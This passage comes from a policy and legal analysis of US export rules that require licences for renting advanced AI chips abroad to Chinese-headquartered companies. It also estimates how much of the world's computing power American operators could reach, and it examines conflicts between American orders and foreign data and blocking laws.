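The rule also covers chips that arrived before November 2026. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips never move. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner, operator or other party making the change must get BIS's permission, whether or not it took part in the original export. If the Malaysian subsidiary bought its chips in 2024 and signs up the Singapore firm in 2027, the contract alone is enough to require a licence.

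The same applies to chips built into a foreign server. American export rules normally ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but a company that knows of a restricted use can't rely on that allowance here.

This could be a problem for a colocation landlord such as YTL, which may not know who logs in to the machines it houses. WilmerHale writes that the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. The landlord would argue that its tenant possesses the servers and that it only supplies the room. The tenant is clearly the easier target for enforcement, but a landlord that knows who uses the machines would be unwise to rely on that argument.

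Data centres that were already serving covered companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Applying by then may not be enough, since the text requires them to obtain the licence. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is vaguer than a fine. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the "significant volume" of computing that triggers the deadline, and suggests more than 12 million TPP as a reasonable reading. Shipments already on the way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

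BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products a shop displays or which video comes next. The data centre may provide any amount of computing for them without a licence, as long as the exporter tells BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks were done. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and it may not generate text, images, audio, video or software. Companies such as ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations, would benefit.

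The exception will be difficult to police, because an operator that rents out whole machines cannot see whether a customer is using them to recommend videos or train a chatbot. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says that the exception does not extend to systems that incorporate generative models, and a developer might add one to its recommender to understand what a video is about. Katten also found that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts the rule itself. The introduction gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, whereas the rule exempts them. The firm advises clients to check with BIS before relying on the exception.

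### Were these rentals already illegal?

Besides restricting future rentals, BIS announced that some past ones had needed a licence. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" that has its headquarters in China or another listed place. Many lawyers took "for an entity" to mean an entity that would receive the chips. BIS now states that the phrase also covers sales on such an entity's behalf, for example where it paid for the chips indirectly or was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

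The two provisions only partly overlap, as a few invented cases show. In each case, a single Chinese company rents H100s from one data centre.

| H100s at the site | Rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | New section 744.24 | Section 744.23, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No licence needed | No licence needed |
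| 10,000 | 4,900 | 77.6 million | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 95 million | Licence needed | Licence needed |

In BIS's example, one entity is the main user. If six unrelated Chinese companies each used 15% of a site, together they would use 90% of it, but the older section may not cover them because none would use more than half.

Nvidia's 49% limit on its cloud partners' Chinese business happens to fall just below BIS's 50% line. A partner that kept to Nvidia's limit should be safe under section 744.23, provided that no Chinese company had bought the chips through that partner. The limit offers little protection under section 744.24, because 49% of a large site's chips is far more than 758. A separate 50% limit applies to chips that Nvidia and its rivals sell directly into China. Under the January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200, BIS considers these sales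 case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including a cap on volume at half of what it sells to American customers.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past data centre deals contestable, and National Law Review likens it to sleight of hand. The record gives them considerable support. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. When it wrote section 744.23 in October 2023, it also asked the public how to deal with Chinese companies that rent chips, a question that Heim and Egan answered that December. That question would have been odd if the same rule had already settled the matter. In May 2025 BIS described training for Chinese companies through cloud providers as a red flag for weapons or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A general licence requirement would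 have made most of that warning unnecessary.

BIS had also given operators something close to an assurance. According to Crowell & Moring, when BIS confirmed its headquarters test in guidance on 31 May 2026, it added that the guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips if their activities complied with the export rules. BIS can answer that this covered only operators who were complying, and that on its present reading some were not. It can also argue that "for" is broader than "to" and that the drafters presumably chose it for a reason.

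BIS's reading is most convincing where a Chinese company arranged the purchase. If it chose the chips, paid for them in advance and used nearly all of them, an ordinary reader could agree that the seller had exported them "for" that company. The reading is weaker for an operator that bought chips on its own account and later found that one customer had grown to 55%. The 2023 text gives no percentage, and a company could hardly have known that half was the limit. Self-reporting is also risky for such an operator, because it would be admitting to an offence that a court might not recognise. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before self-reporting.

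### Five countries, and an easier path for American companies

Separately, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of these countries, now needs a licence, whoever will use the chips. BIS thinks the risk of diversion to forbidden buyers is unacceptable there. When it reviews an application, it will consider American security, how well the country's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The United Arab Emirates comes under an older licence requirement, with a presumption of approval.

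The operator's nationality helps in only one case. The licence requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report that identifies the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the following month.

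In the hypothetical case, the Malaysian subsidiary can go on importing chips without this licence because its parent is American. A Malaysian-owned competitor next door needs one for every purchase, even if it serves only Malaysian hospitals. The competitor may wait longer for its machines and find it harder to win customers. If the American company sold its subsidiary to a local buyer, the site would lose the exemption.

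Even with the exemption, the subsidiary needs permission under section 744.24 to rent 1,000 chips to the Singapore firm, as does its competitor.

| Requirement | Chip under American export rules? | Customer's headquarters | Operator's nationality | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for data centres that provide over 12 million TPP to covered companies (744.24) | Must be | Decides whether a licence is necessary | Makes no difference | Anywhere outside the US |
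| Chips for a covered company, including as main remote user (744.23) | Must be | Decides whether a licence is necessary | Makes no difference | Anywhere outside the US |
| Advanced AI chips going to or moving within five countries (742.6) | Must be | Not part of the test | American ownership replaces the licence with monthly reports | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |

American authority over data centres abroad therefore comes from the chip, which BIS regards as subject to American law wherever it goes, and not from the nationality principle. The location of the customer's headquarters determines when BIS uses that authority. The exemption for American companies favours businesses that BIS trusts more, or can act against more easily if they break the rules. A site that used only chips designed and made without American technology would fall outside all three requirements,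 even if an American company ran it. The limits on what US persons may support, which do rest on nationality, would still apply.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. But renting out a chip looks like a service. WilmerHale argues that if BIS means to require licences for providing computing capacity as such, it is claiming more authority than before and departing from its own widely cited advice.

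The best defence of the rule is in the Act's definitions. The Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. If a chip in Johor is switched from serving a Malaysian bank to training a model for a Beijing company, its use has arguably changed, although it has not moved. BIS has long made exports depend on what the buyer does with the goods, as in the rules on missiles and nuclear explosives. On this view, BIS has only added one more forbidden use.

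Critics can reply that the operator's use of the chip hasn't changed, since it rents the chip out both before and after. If every new tenant counted as a new end user, a cloud company would make thousands of in-country transfers a day, and BIS's older advice would have been wrong about the entire industry. BIS can avoid that result by relying on the change of use rather than the change of customer. That works reasonably well for a new contract with a Chinese company, but less well for the 90-day deadline, because an operator that continues an existing contract hasn't changed anything. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift in such a case.

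The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would settle the question for the future. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' access over the internet to items covered by the export rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it is pending in the Senate. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

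BIS had lobbied for the bill, which critics take as an admission that it lacked the power. This is some evidence, but not conclusive, since agencies also support laws that would settle doubts about a power they already claim. The vote shows very broad support for the policy in the House, but a bill that only one chamber has passed gives BIS no authority. Passing it now would also do little to justify BIS's claims about rentals in 2023 or 2024.

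A court may not decide the matter soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal rule, and chip sellers are reluctant to sue because they depend on BIS for licences. A company that BIS tried to fine for a past rental would have more reason to fight, and its case might be the first in which a judge considers whether "for an entity" ever meant what BIS now says it means.

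### The arguments over its likely effects

The rule's supporters begin by arguing that if the United States has good reason to stop a company in Shanghai from buying a thousand H100s, it has the same reason to stop that company from using them remotely in Johor. The older controls had created a business in avoiding them. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that the new rule would raise Chinese AI firms' costs and slow their innovation. Supporters want the rule to have those effects.

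Li also calls the controls great news for Chinese chipmakers, who "have the whole Chinese market". If Chinese developers move to domestic chips in domestic data centres, American officials can no longer have those developers' computing monitored or cut off. Heim and Egan gave this as one reason to monitor rentals instead of restricting whole countries.

How soon that could happen depends on Chinese factories. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that domestic producers haven't been able to meet demand, though this might begin to change in 2027 after four years of work to replace the tools the United States had withheld. Steven Hai of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University said Beijing wants developers to switch to domestic chips anyway, pointing to the emphasis on homegrown technology in the current five-year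 plan. So the rule may well hold Chinese developers back for a year or two, while shortages last, and matter much less afterwards. There will be no useful evidence to test this forecast until operators have responded to the February deadline.

The rule also creates work for companies with no Chinese business. Holland & Knight expect a significant new burden at every stage, from chip designers to cloud companies. A Brazilian operator with only Brazilian customers must now wait for a licence and document its clients' owners before it can buy a server. The wording also leaves a lot to BIS's judgment. BIS can tell a company by letter that particular shipments need a licence, even if they otherwise would not. It has promised to look at each application to serve Chinese companies but hasn't explained how it will weigh them.

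Operators may find it simplest to refuse all Chinese customers, including the small and harmless ones that the threshold was meant to exempt. A data centre that rents 100 chips to a Shanghai hospital does not break the rule, but it has to keep proving to every chip seller that the total is still below 758.

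## How much of the world's computing power could be reached through operators?

The November 2026 rule reaches foreign data centres mainly through American chips. If the US government acted through operators instead, it could reach only the sites that American companies run. Richardson and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the world's computing capacity is either in the United States or run by an American company abroad. Capacity on American soil, which the United States can regulate as territory, accounts for 54 percentage points. The nationality principle adds the other 22, for which the evidence is much weaker.

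### 775 projects outside the United States

The researchers looked for data centre projects in 193 countries in the second and third quarters of 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and trade databases. They took no data from the AI's summaries and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with reported investment of $360 billion.

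To identify operators, they began with a list of well-known cloud companies, treated each one as an operator by default, and then checked whether it had acted as one. The American list included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but also Equinix, which mainly rents out space for other companies' machines. The Chinese list included Huawei, Alibaba and the big telecoms companies.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
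|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| A company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

By these shares, the average American-run project was about four times as large as the average of the rest. Part of that gap may come from how companies announce their plans. A large cloud company often publishes one figure for several years of spending at several sites, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that a single entry may cover more than one facility. Some of the money may never be spent, since 12% of the projects, and 30% of those in Malaysia, had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers.

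The paper also gives foreign companies' share of the investment as about 53%, which is slightly too high. That figure adds the American 48% to the Chinese 5%, but most of the Chinese 5% is in China, where those companies are domestic. Chinese companies operated only about 1% of the total outside China. Foreign companies therefore operated about half of the investment, and domestic ones about 15% instead of 11%.

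In 26 countries across the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East, all the investment that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator was American. In eight others, mostly in Africa and South Asia and including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, it was all Chinese. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had investment linked to both. American companies generally had the larger share, except in Namibia, where the shares were equal. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. These projects may have local operators, or their operators may not have been announced yet.

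### Testing the 76%

The 54% comes from a market research firm, not from the 775 projects. The calculation assumes that American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

Using the 56% for AI projects instead gives 80%. The total is not very sensitive to the share that American companies run abroad. If that share were 24%, the total would be 65%, and with no American operators abroad it would be 54%.

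The most obvious problem is that the 48% in the formula counts every project with an unknown operator as non-American. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for 48 of every 64 dollars, or 75%, and using that share raises the total to about 89%. That is probably too high, because a project run by Amazon gets more press coverage than one run by a local telecoms company, so the unknown operators are less likely to be American than the known ones. If every unknown operator were American, the total would be about 93%.

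China creates an error in the opposite direction. Richardson and colleagues warn that some countries deliberately under-report their computing projects and that the gaps are largest for China. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025), the source of the 54%, puts China's share at about a third of the capacity outside the United States, or roughly 15% of the world total. The formula treats American companies as running 48% of that too, but they run very little of it because foreign cloud companies rely on Chinese partners there. 21Vianet, for example, runs Microsoft's cloud service in China.

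Correcting for this means applying the American share only to the 31% of capacity outside both countries. Excluding projects that Chinese companies run in China, the American share of investment is about 50%, or 80% if unknown operators are also excluded. The table compares the results. Its last row uses newer figures from Epoch AI for the location of AI chips.

| Calculation | In the United States | Elsewhere, run by American companies | Total |
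|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 54% | 48% of 46% | 76% |
| Published estimate, AI projects | 54% | 56% of 46% | 80% |
| Known operators only | 54% | 75% of 46% | 89% |
| China counted separately | 54% | 50% of 31% | 69% |
| China counted separately, known operators only | 54% | 80% of 31% | 79% |
| AI chips by location, China counted separately | 72% | 56% of 18% | 82% |

The two corrections nearly cancel out, so 76% may be about right, though partly by luck.

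The formula also combines two different measures. Synergy Research Group counted megawatts of computing equipment at the large data centres of 19 cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024, so a megawatt of ordinary web servers counted as much as a megawatt of AI chips. These large sites held 44% of the world's data centre capacity in early 2025, according to TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. The 54% therefore covers less than half of that capacity, while the 775 projects include public supercomputers and other sites that Synergy did not count.

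The dataset is measured in dollars instead of megawatts, and the same sum can buy very different things. Indosat paid about $100 million for the 2,304 Nvidia chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta. At a rule-of-thumb cost of $10 million a megawatt, that sum would build a 10-megawatt data hall without chips. Both would count equally towards the 48%. Construction costs also vary between countries, and large buyers get discounts.

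The data also stop at the third quarter of 2024, before the largest wave of AI construction. The 21 companies in Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) made $142 billion in capital investments worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate they would match the dataset's $360 billion total in under eight months, although their figure includes American sites.

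### An Oxford count of cloud regions

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeats a count of cloud regions that the same Oxford researchers made in 2023, this time with nine providers instead of six. The additions are Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, all from Europe. The paper estimates that the nine have about 70% of the world market for public cloud services. It measures compute sovereignty by territory, provider and chip vendor.

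The study counted 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the 132 were in 33 countries, though other accounts of the study give 32 or 34. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training, while the other nine had chips suited only to running finished models. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

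The results by provider are much more lopsided. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. Since only 26 regions were in the United States, American companies must have run at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere, or 58%. That is close to the 56% of AI investment in the other dataset, even though the two teams counted different things. But the Oxford figure is biased upwards because the study left out local cloud companies. ITPro quotes the study's warning that these companies may matter in their home markets.

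The two studies disagree much more about China. Chinese providers had 39 regions with AI chips, but China had only 22 such regions across all providers, so at least 17 of the Chinese providers' regions were abroad. That is about 15% of all AI regions outside China, whereas Chinese companies made only 1% of the investment outside China in the dataset. Chinese companies may publish fewer investment figures, or their foreign regions may be small. A count of regions can't test these explanations because, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* confirms, it doesn't measure how many chips each region has.

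A country can do well on one of the study's three measures and badly on another. Brazil has AI chips on its soil, but none of the nine providers is Brazilian. Deutsche Telekom has teamed up with Nvidia to build a "sovereign" AI cloud with a German operator but American chips. The study found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries were sovereign by the stricter test of having domestic data centres run by domestic companies. Most of the AI chips on offer came from Nvidia. Richardson and colleagues likewise found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, so American chips are more widespread than American operators.

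### Ownership figures from 2026

Newer data come closer to measuring AI compute directly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips had gone since 2022. About 72% of their computing power went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

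The United States has a territorial claim to 72% of AI compute even if its companies run nothing abroad, and it would reach only 90% if they ran every data centre outside China. Any estimate of American reach should therefore fall between those figures. If American companies run 56% of the 18% outside both countries, matching the American share of AI investment, the total is 82%, and the nationality principle contributes only about 10 points instead of 22.

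The contribution from operators abroad is shrinking because new chips increasingly go to the United States. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new computing power at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The sites abroad still matter a good deal to American officials because Chinese developers rent chips there that they cannot buy.

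Outside the United States, ownership of computing power is even more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. American companies as a whole must own more, since the five exclude specialised firms such as CoreWeave. Most of the chips in this 71% are also among the 72% on American soil, so the two shares cannot be added together.

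The ownership data in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* are fairly useful for studying operators, because they list rented chips under the cloud company, not the AI developer that uses them. But Epoch AI assigns owners informally, and some sites have several owners. The data also don't show where a company's chips are, and Epoch AI says American cloud companies often build abroad. Adding locations would produce a much better estimate than the 76%.

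Nobody knows how much of this compute Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they have about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including chips they can use remotely abroad. Chips that an American operator rents to a Chinese company in Malaysia would therefore count as American in the dataset and towards China's total in ChinaTalk's estimate. A separate calculation, based on what Chinese models would need for training and for serving users, gave nearly the same number. ChinaTalk calls a precise answer unknowable, mainly because little is known about remote use and smuggling. For this reason, it supports a know-your-customer scheme even if the government only wants to measure the problem.

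### Who runs the Gulf's data centres?

The Gulf shows how hard it has become to assign one nationality to a data centre. Marmore MENA's *Is the GCC the Next Global AI Data Centre Hub?* (2026) counted more than 174 active and planned projects in the six Gulf states in August, worth over $93 billion, or about a quarter of the investment that Richardson and colleagues recorded outside the United States two years earlier. State investment funds are providing much of the Gulf investment.

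The United Arab Emirates has more than 400 megawatts of colocation capacity in operation. The main operators are the local companies Khazna and Gulf Data Hub and the American company Equinix, according to Informa Connect. Local companies can have foreign owners too. For example, the American investment firm KKR has bought a stake in Gulf Data Hub. Google runs a cloud region in the country, and Amazon has committed $1 billion through a partnership with the Emirati telecoms group e&.

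The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* says G42, an Emirati AI group, leads it with backing from OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. It puts the cost at $500 billion, but that looks like the figure for OpenAI's American project, also called Stargate, and is more than five times Marmore's total for the entire Gulf. Introl's *The Middle East's trillion-dollar bet on AI infrastructure*, a blog post from a company that installs such infrastructure, says G42 will build the campus and operate it with American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had discussed becoming tenants.

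Under the rule Richardson and colleagues used, both G42 and an American tenant selling cloud services from the campus could count as operators. The American claim would be strong over the tenant's own machines but weak over the rest of the site. Because the dataset weights projects by investment, the label for one campus of this size could noticeably change the worldwide percentage.

Saudi Arabia was one of the five countries with both American and Chinese operators in 2024, and most of the investment was American. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* reports that the country has since set up a national company, HUMAIN, to invest and operate across the AI industry. The operator's nationality would give the United States no claim over a data centre run by HUMAIN. The Gulf states still depend on Washington for chips, though, and the Middle East Institute's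 *From Crude to Compute* (2025) lists their chip deals with the United States among the foundations of their plans.

### Exposure to a claim, and control

The 76% is the share of computing power over which the United States could claim legal authority on grounds of territory or nationality. The US government can usually enforce such a claim at home, but several things can prevent it from doing so abroad.

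The dataset classifies operators by where the company has its headquarters, whatever the legal form of the business, so the hypothetical Malaysian site would count as American even though a Malaysian court might disagree. The 48% would be a good measure of reach if parent companies always controlled their subsidiaries' customer accounts, but the dataset does not record who controls them.

The investment figures also don't distinguish between a colocation landlord such as Equinix, which could name its tenants but might not be able to report their training runs, and a cloud company that meters every chip.

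The host country can also reduce American reach by changing who runs its data centres. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* finds that many governments now want full operational control of their clouds, and that some want majority local ownership. A majority-ownership rule would leave American companies as minority partners, with little power to impose customer checks.

American cloud companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, have responded with "sovereign" services that keep data and staff in the customer's country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that such services often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Keeping data in Germany, for example, does not change the nationality of the company that holds it. But if a German company runs the service under licence and holds the only keys, the American supplier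 may be unable to carry out an order from Washington to inspect a customer's work, though it could still stop supplying software updates.

Richardson and colleagues rank American operators as perhaps the second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after export controls on chips. They expect the United States to have to negotiate its claims with host countries. American operators would rank higher if other countries learned to make competitive chips without American technology, because American companies would still run many of the data centres, and lower if sovereignty rules put more sites under local operators. Deloitte predicts that the share of AI compute managed by companies from outside the United States and China will rise from roughly 10% to 20% by 2030, which would still leave American and Chinese companies managing about four-fifths.

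## What happens when the host state and the operator's home state disagree?

American officials and foreign governments have argued for more than a decade over whether an American cloud company must hand over files it stores abroad. Those disputes are the best guide to what would happen if Washington ordered an operator to check or refuse a customer and the host government objected. Few such conflicts over AI computing have become public. In November 2026 Malaysia told its data centres to follow the new American rule instead of objecting to it.

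### Emails in Dublin

In December 2013, a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails as part of a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the basic account records kept in the United States but refused to produce the messages, which were in a data centre in Dublin. An employee in the United States could have retrieved them with an internal program, without anyone in Ireland having to act.

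The US government argued that the warrant regulated an American company's conduct at home. Microsoft replied that copying a customer's emails from a data centre in Ireland was a search in Ireland, and that the government should request them under the two countries' treaty on helping each other with criminal investigations. Ireland told the courts that it would consider such a request quickly. In 2016 an appeals court sided with Microsoft. It reasoned that the 1986 law behind the warrant protected privacy, that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, and that Congress had not extended the law abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress changed the law a month later and the justices never decided it.

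### What the CLOUD Act requires

The new law, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act), requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) describes this as a duty of companies incorporated in the United States, but the Act can also bind a foreign provider that does enough business there for American courts to have jurisdiction over it. Investigators still need a judge's warrant, based on probable cause, to read the contents of messages. The Act does not require providers to break encryption, so a provider without the key can produce only unreadable files.

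A provider can ask the judge to cancel or narrow a warrant on grounds of comity, meaning respect for another country's law. The Act gives it 14 days to do so. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the provider faces abroad, the customer's connections to the United States and whether investigators could get the data in time some other way.

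Only governments that have signed an executive agreement with the United States under the Act can qualify. The British agreement took effect in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024. In these agreements, each side removes its legal obstacles so that the other's police can send orders straight to companies. The US Justice Department told Congress that by October 2024 British authorities had sent American companies about 20,000 orders under the British agreement, while American authorities had sent British companies 63. Providers in Germany or Malaysia, which have no such agreement, must rely on older case law, which gives judges more freedom to disregard the foreign rule.

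### China's intelligence law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. It also lets intelligence agencies work abroad and sets out no court procedure for companies to contest a request before complying. A state that hosts Chinese operators therefore has reason to ask whether the duty applies to them there.

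Lawyers working for Huawei told American regulators in 2018 that China's National Intelligence Law did not bind the company's foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the law contains no such exemption, and that a company based in China could hardly refuse its government regardless of the law's wording. Others point out that the law requires help only "in accordance with law" and tells agencies to respect people's rights. The text supports Clarke on the exemption, but his second point matters more, because a parent in Shenzhen can pass an instruction to a subsidiary in Riyadh whether or not the law binds the subsidiary directly.

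There is little public evidence of what Chinese agencies have asked cloud companies to do abroad, and such requests would normally be secret. American intelligence orders are secret too. But American criminal warrants go through courts, and the large American providers publish counts of them, so a host government can get some idea of how often Washington uses that power.

### Laws that forbid obedience

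Several governments have responded with laws that restrict when companies may obey foreign orders. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, European authorities may recognise a foreign court's or agency's demand for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. A company may still be able to use the regulation's other grounds for sending data abroad. If none applies and it sends the data anyway, it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

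Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends a similar rule to non-personal data held in the EU. Cloud providers must take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with European law. Without an international agreement, they may comply with a foreign order only if it is specific and proportionate and a court in that country can review it and take European interests into account. They must hand over as little as possible and usually tell the customer first. AI model weights are probably non-personal data in most cases, so Article 32 would matter more than the GDPR's Article 48 if the US government demanded a copy of a model that a customer had trained in Frankfurt.

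China's Data Security Law similarly forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

Blocking laws go further because they cover any kind of compliance, not only data transfers. The European Union passed one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It forbids European companies to comply with the listed American laws and lets those who lose money as a result sue for damages. China adopted blocking rules in 2021 and first used them on 2 May 2026, when its commerce ministry ordered companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners, as Yilmaz (2026) reports in *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms*.

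By then China had strengthened these powers with two decrees. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) lists Decree 835's tools, including orders forbidding compliance, a list of "malicious" entities and a right to sue for damages. The prohibitions apply to parties inside and outside China, according to Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*. Under Decree 834, which concerns supply chains, foreign companies that disrupt supply to Chinese ones can face investigation, trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions, as Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) explains. A Malaysian operator that cut off a Chinese developer because of the American chip rule might fall under either decree. Its risk would depend on whether it had staff, assets or customers in China.

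### An operator with two orders

Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt through a German subsidiary. American prosecutors suspect one of the data centre's customers, a French AI developer, of helping hackers, and obtain a warrant for the developer's files.

1. The prosecutors serve the warrant on the parent in the United States. If engineers there can copy the files, the parent controls them. If only German staff can, the parent can argue that it does not, though American judges often treat a wholly owned subsidiary's records as the parent's.
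2. The parent asks the judge to cancel the warrant. It cannot use the CLOUD Act's own procedure, since neither Germany nor France has an agreement, so the judge applies the older and looser balancing test.
3. In Germany, the subsidiary looks for a lawful way to comply. It needs a ground under the data protection regulation for any personal data, and has to satisfy Article 32 for the rest.
4. The parent asks the prosecutors to send their request through the treaty between the two governments instead. That would remove the conflict, but it can take many months.
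5. If the judge insists, the parent must choose between daily fines in the United States and a possible fine in Europe.

American judges have usually not accepted a foreign prohibition alone as an excuse for withholding evidence. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing evidence to foreigners did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it. In 2019 three Chinese banks refused to give American prosecutors the records of a Hong Kong company suspected of moving money for North Korea, because Chinese law required the request to go through Beijing. A judge fined each bank $50,000 a day, and an appeals court upheld the fines. That is about $18 million a year, which a very large bank could afford. One of the banks had no American branch, but the government could have cut off its access to its accounts at American banks, and therefore to dollar payments.

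The size of the penalties also mattered in a European case that is closer to an order about computing. In 2018, after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary ended the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. The bank sued under the 1996 blocking law. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may not end a contract in order to comply with the blocked sanctions, even if no American official has told it to. If the evidence suggests that this was the motive, the company must prove it had another reason. But the Court told the German judges to consider whether keeping the customer would cost the company too much. The maximum German fine was €500,000, while the Telekom group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

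Cutting off a service can also produce a quick political reaction. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of new European sanctions that India had not adopted. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the accounts within days, before the court had ruled. According to Tech Times, Microsoft also cancelled the email account of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague after the Trump administration sanctioned him. Microsoft has denied that it stopped serving the court itself.

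These outcomes suggest that an operator generally obeys the state that can hurt it more, unless the other state or its courts act quickly. That state is nearly always the United States for an American cloud company, and it may be the United States even for a German telecoms group.

### Can a host state design the conflict away?

Host governments and cloud companies have tried several arrangements to limit a foreign state's control over cloud services and data. Stanford HAI's survey describes the mildest, in which the American company still owns and runs the cloud but keeps data in the host country and adds technical controls. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, and to compensate customers if the companies disclose data in breach of European law. Stanford HAI points out that by making these promises, the two companies admit that American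 jurisdiction remains. Amazon has gone further and separated a European cloud from the rest of its network, but it still owns that cloud.

In another arrangement, a local company runs the service on American software. In France, for example, Orange and Capgemini do this with Microsoft's products through a joint company called Bleu. This can keep the American supplier out of customers' files, but the supplier still controls the software.

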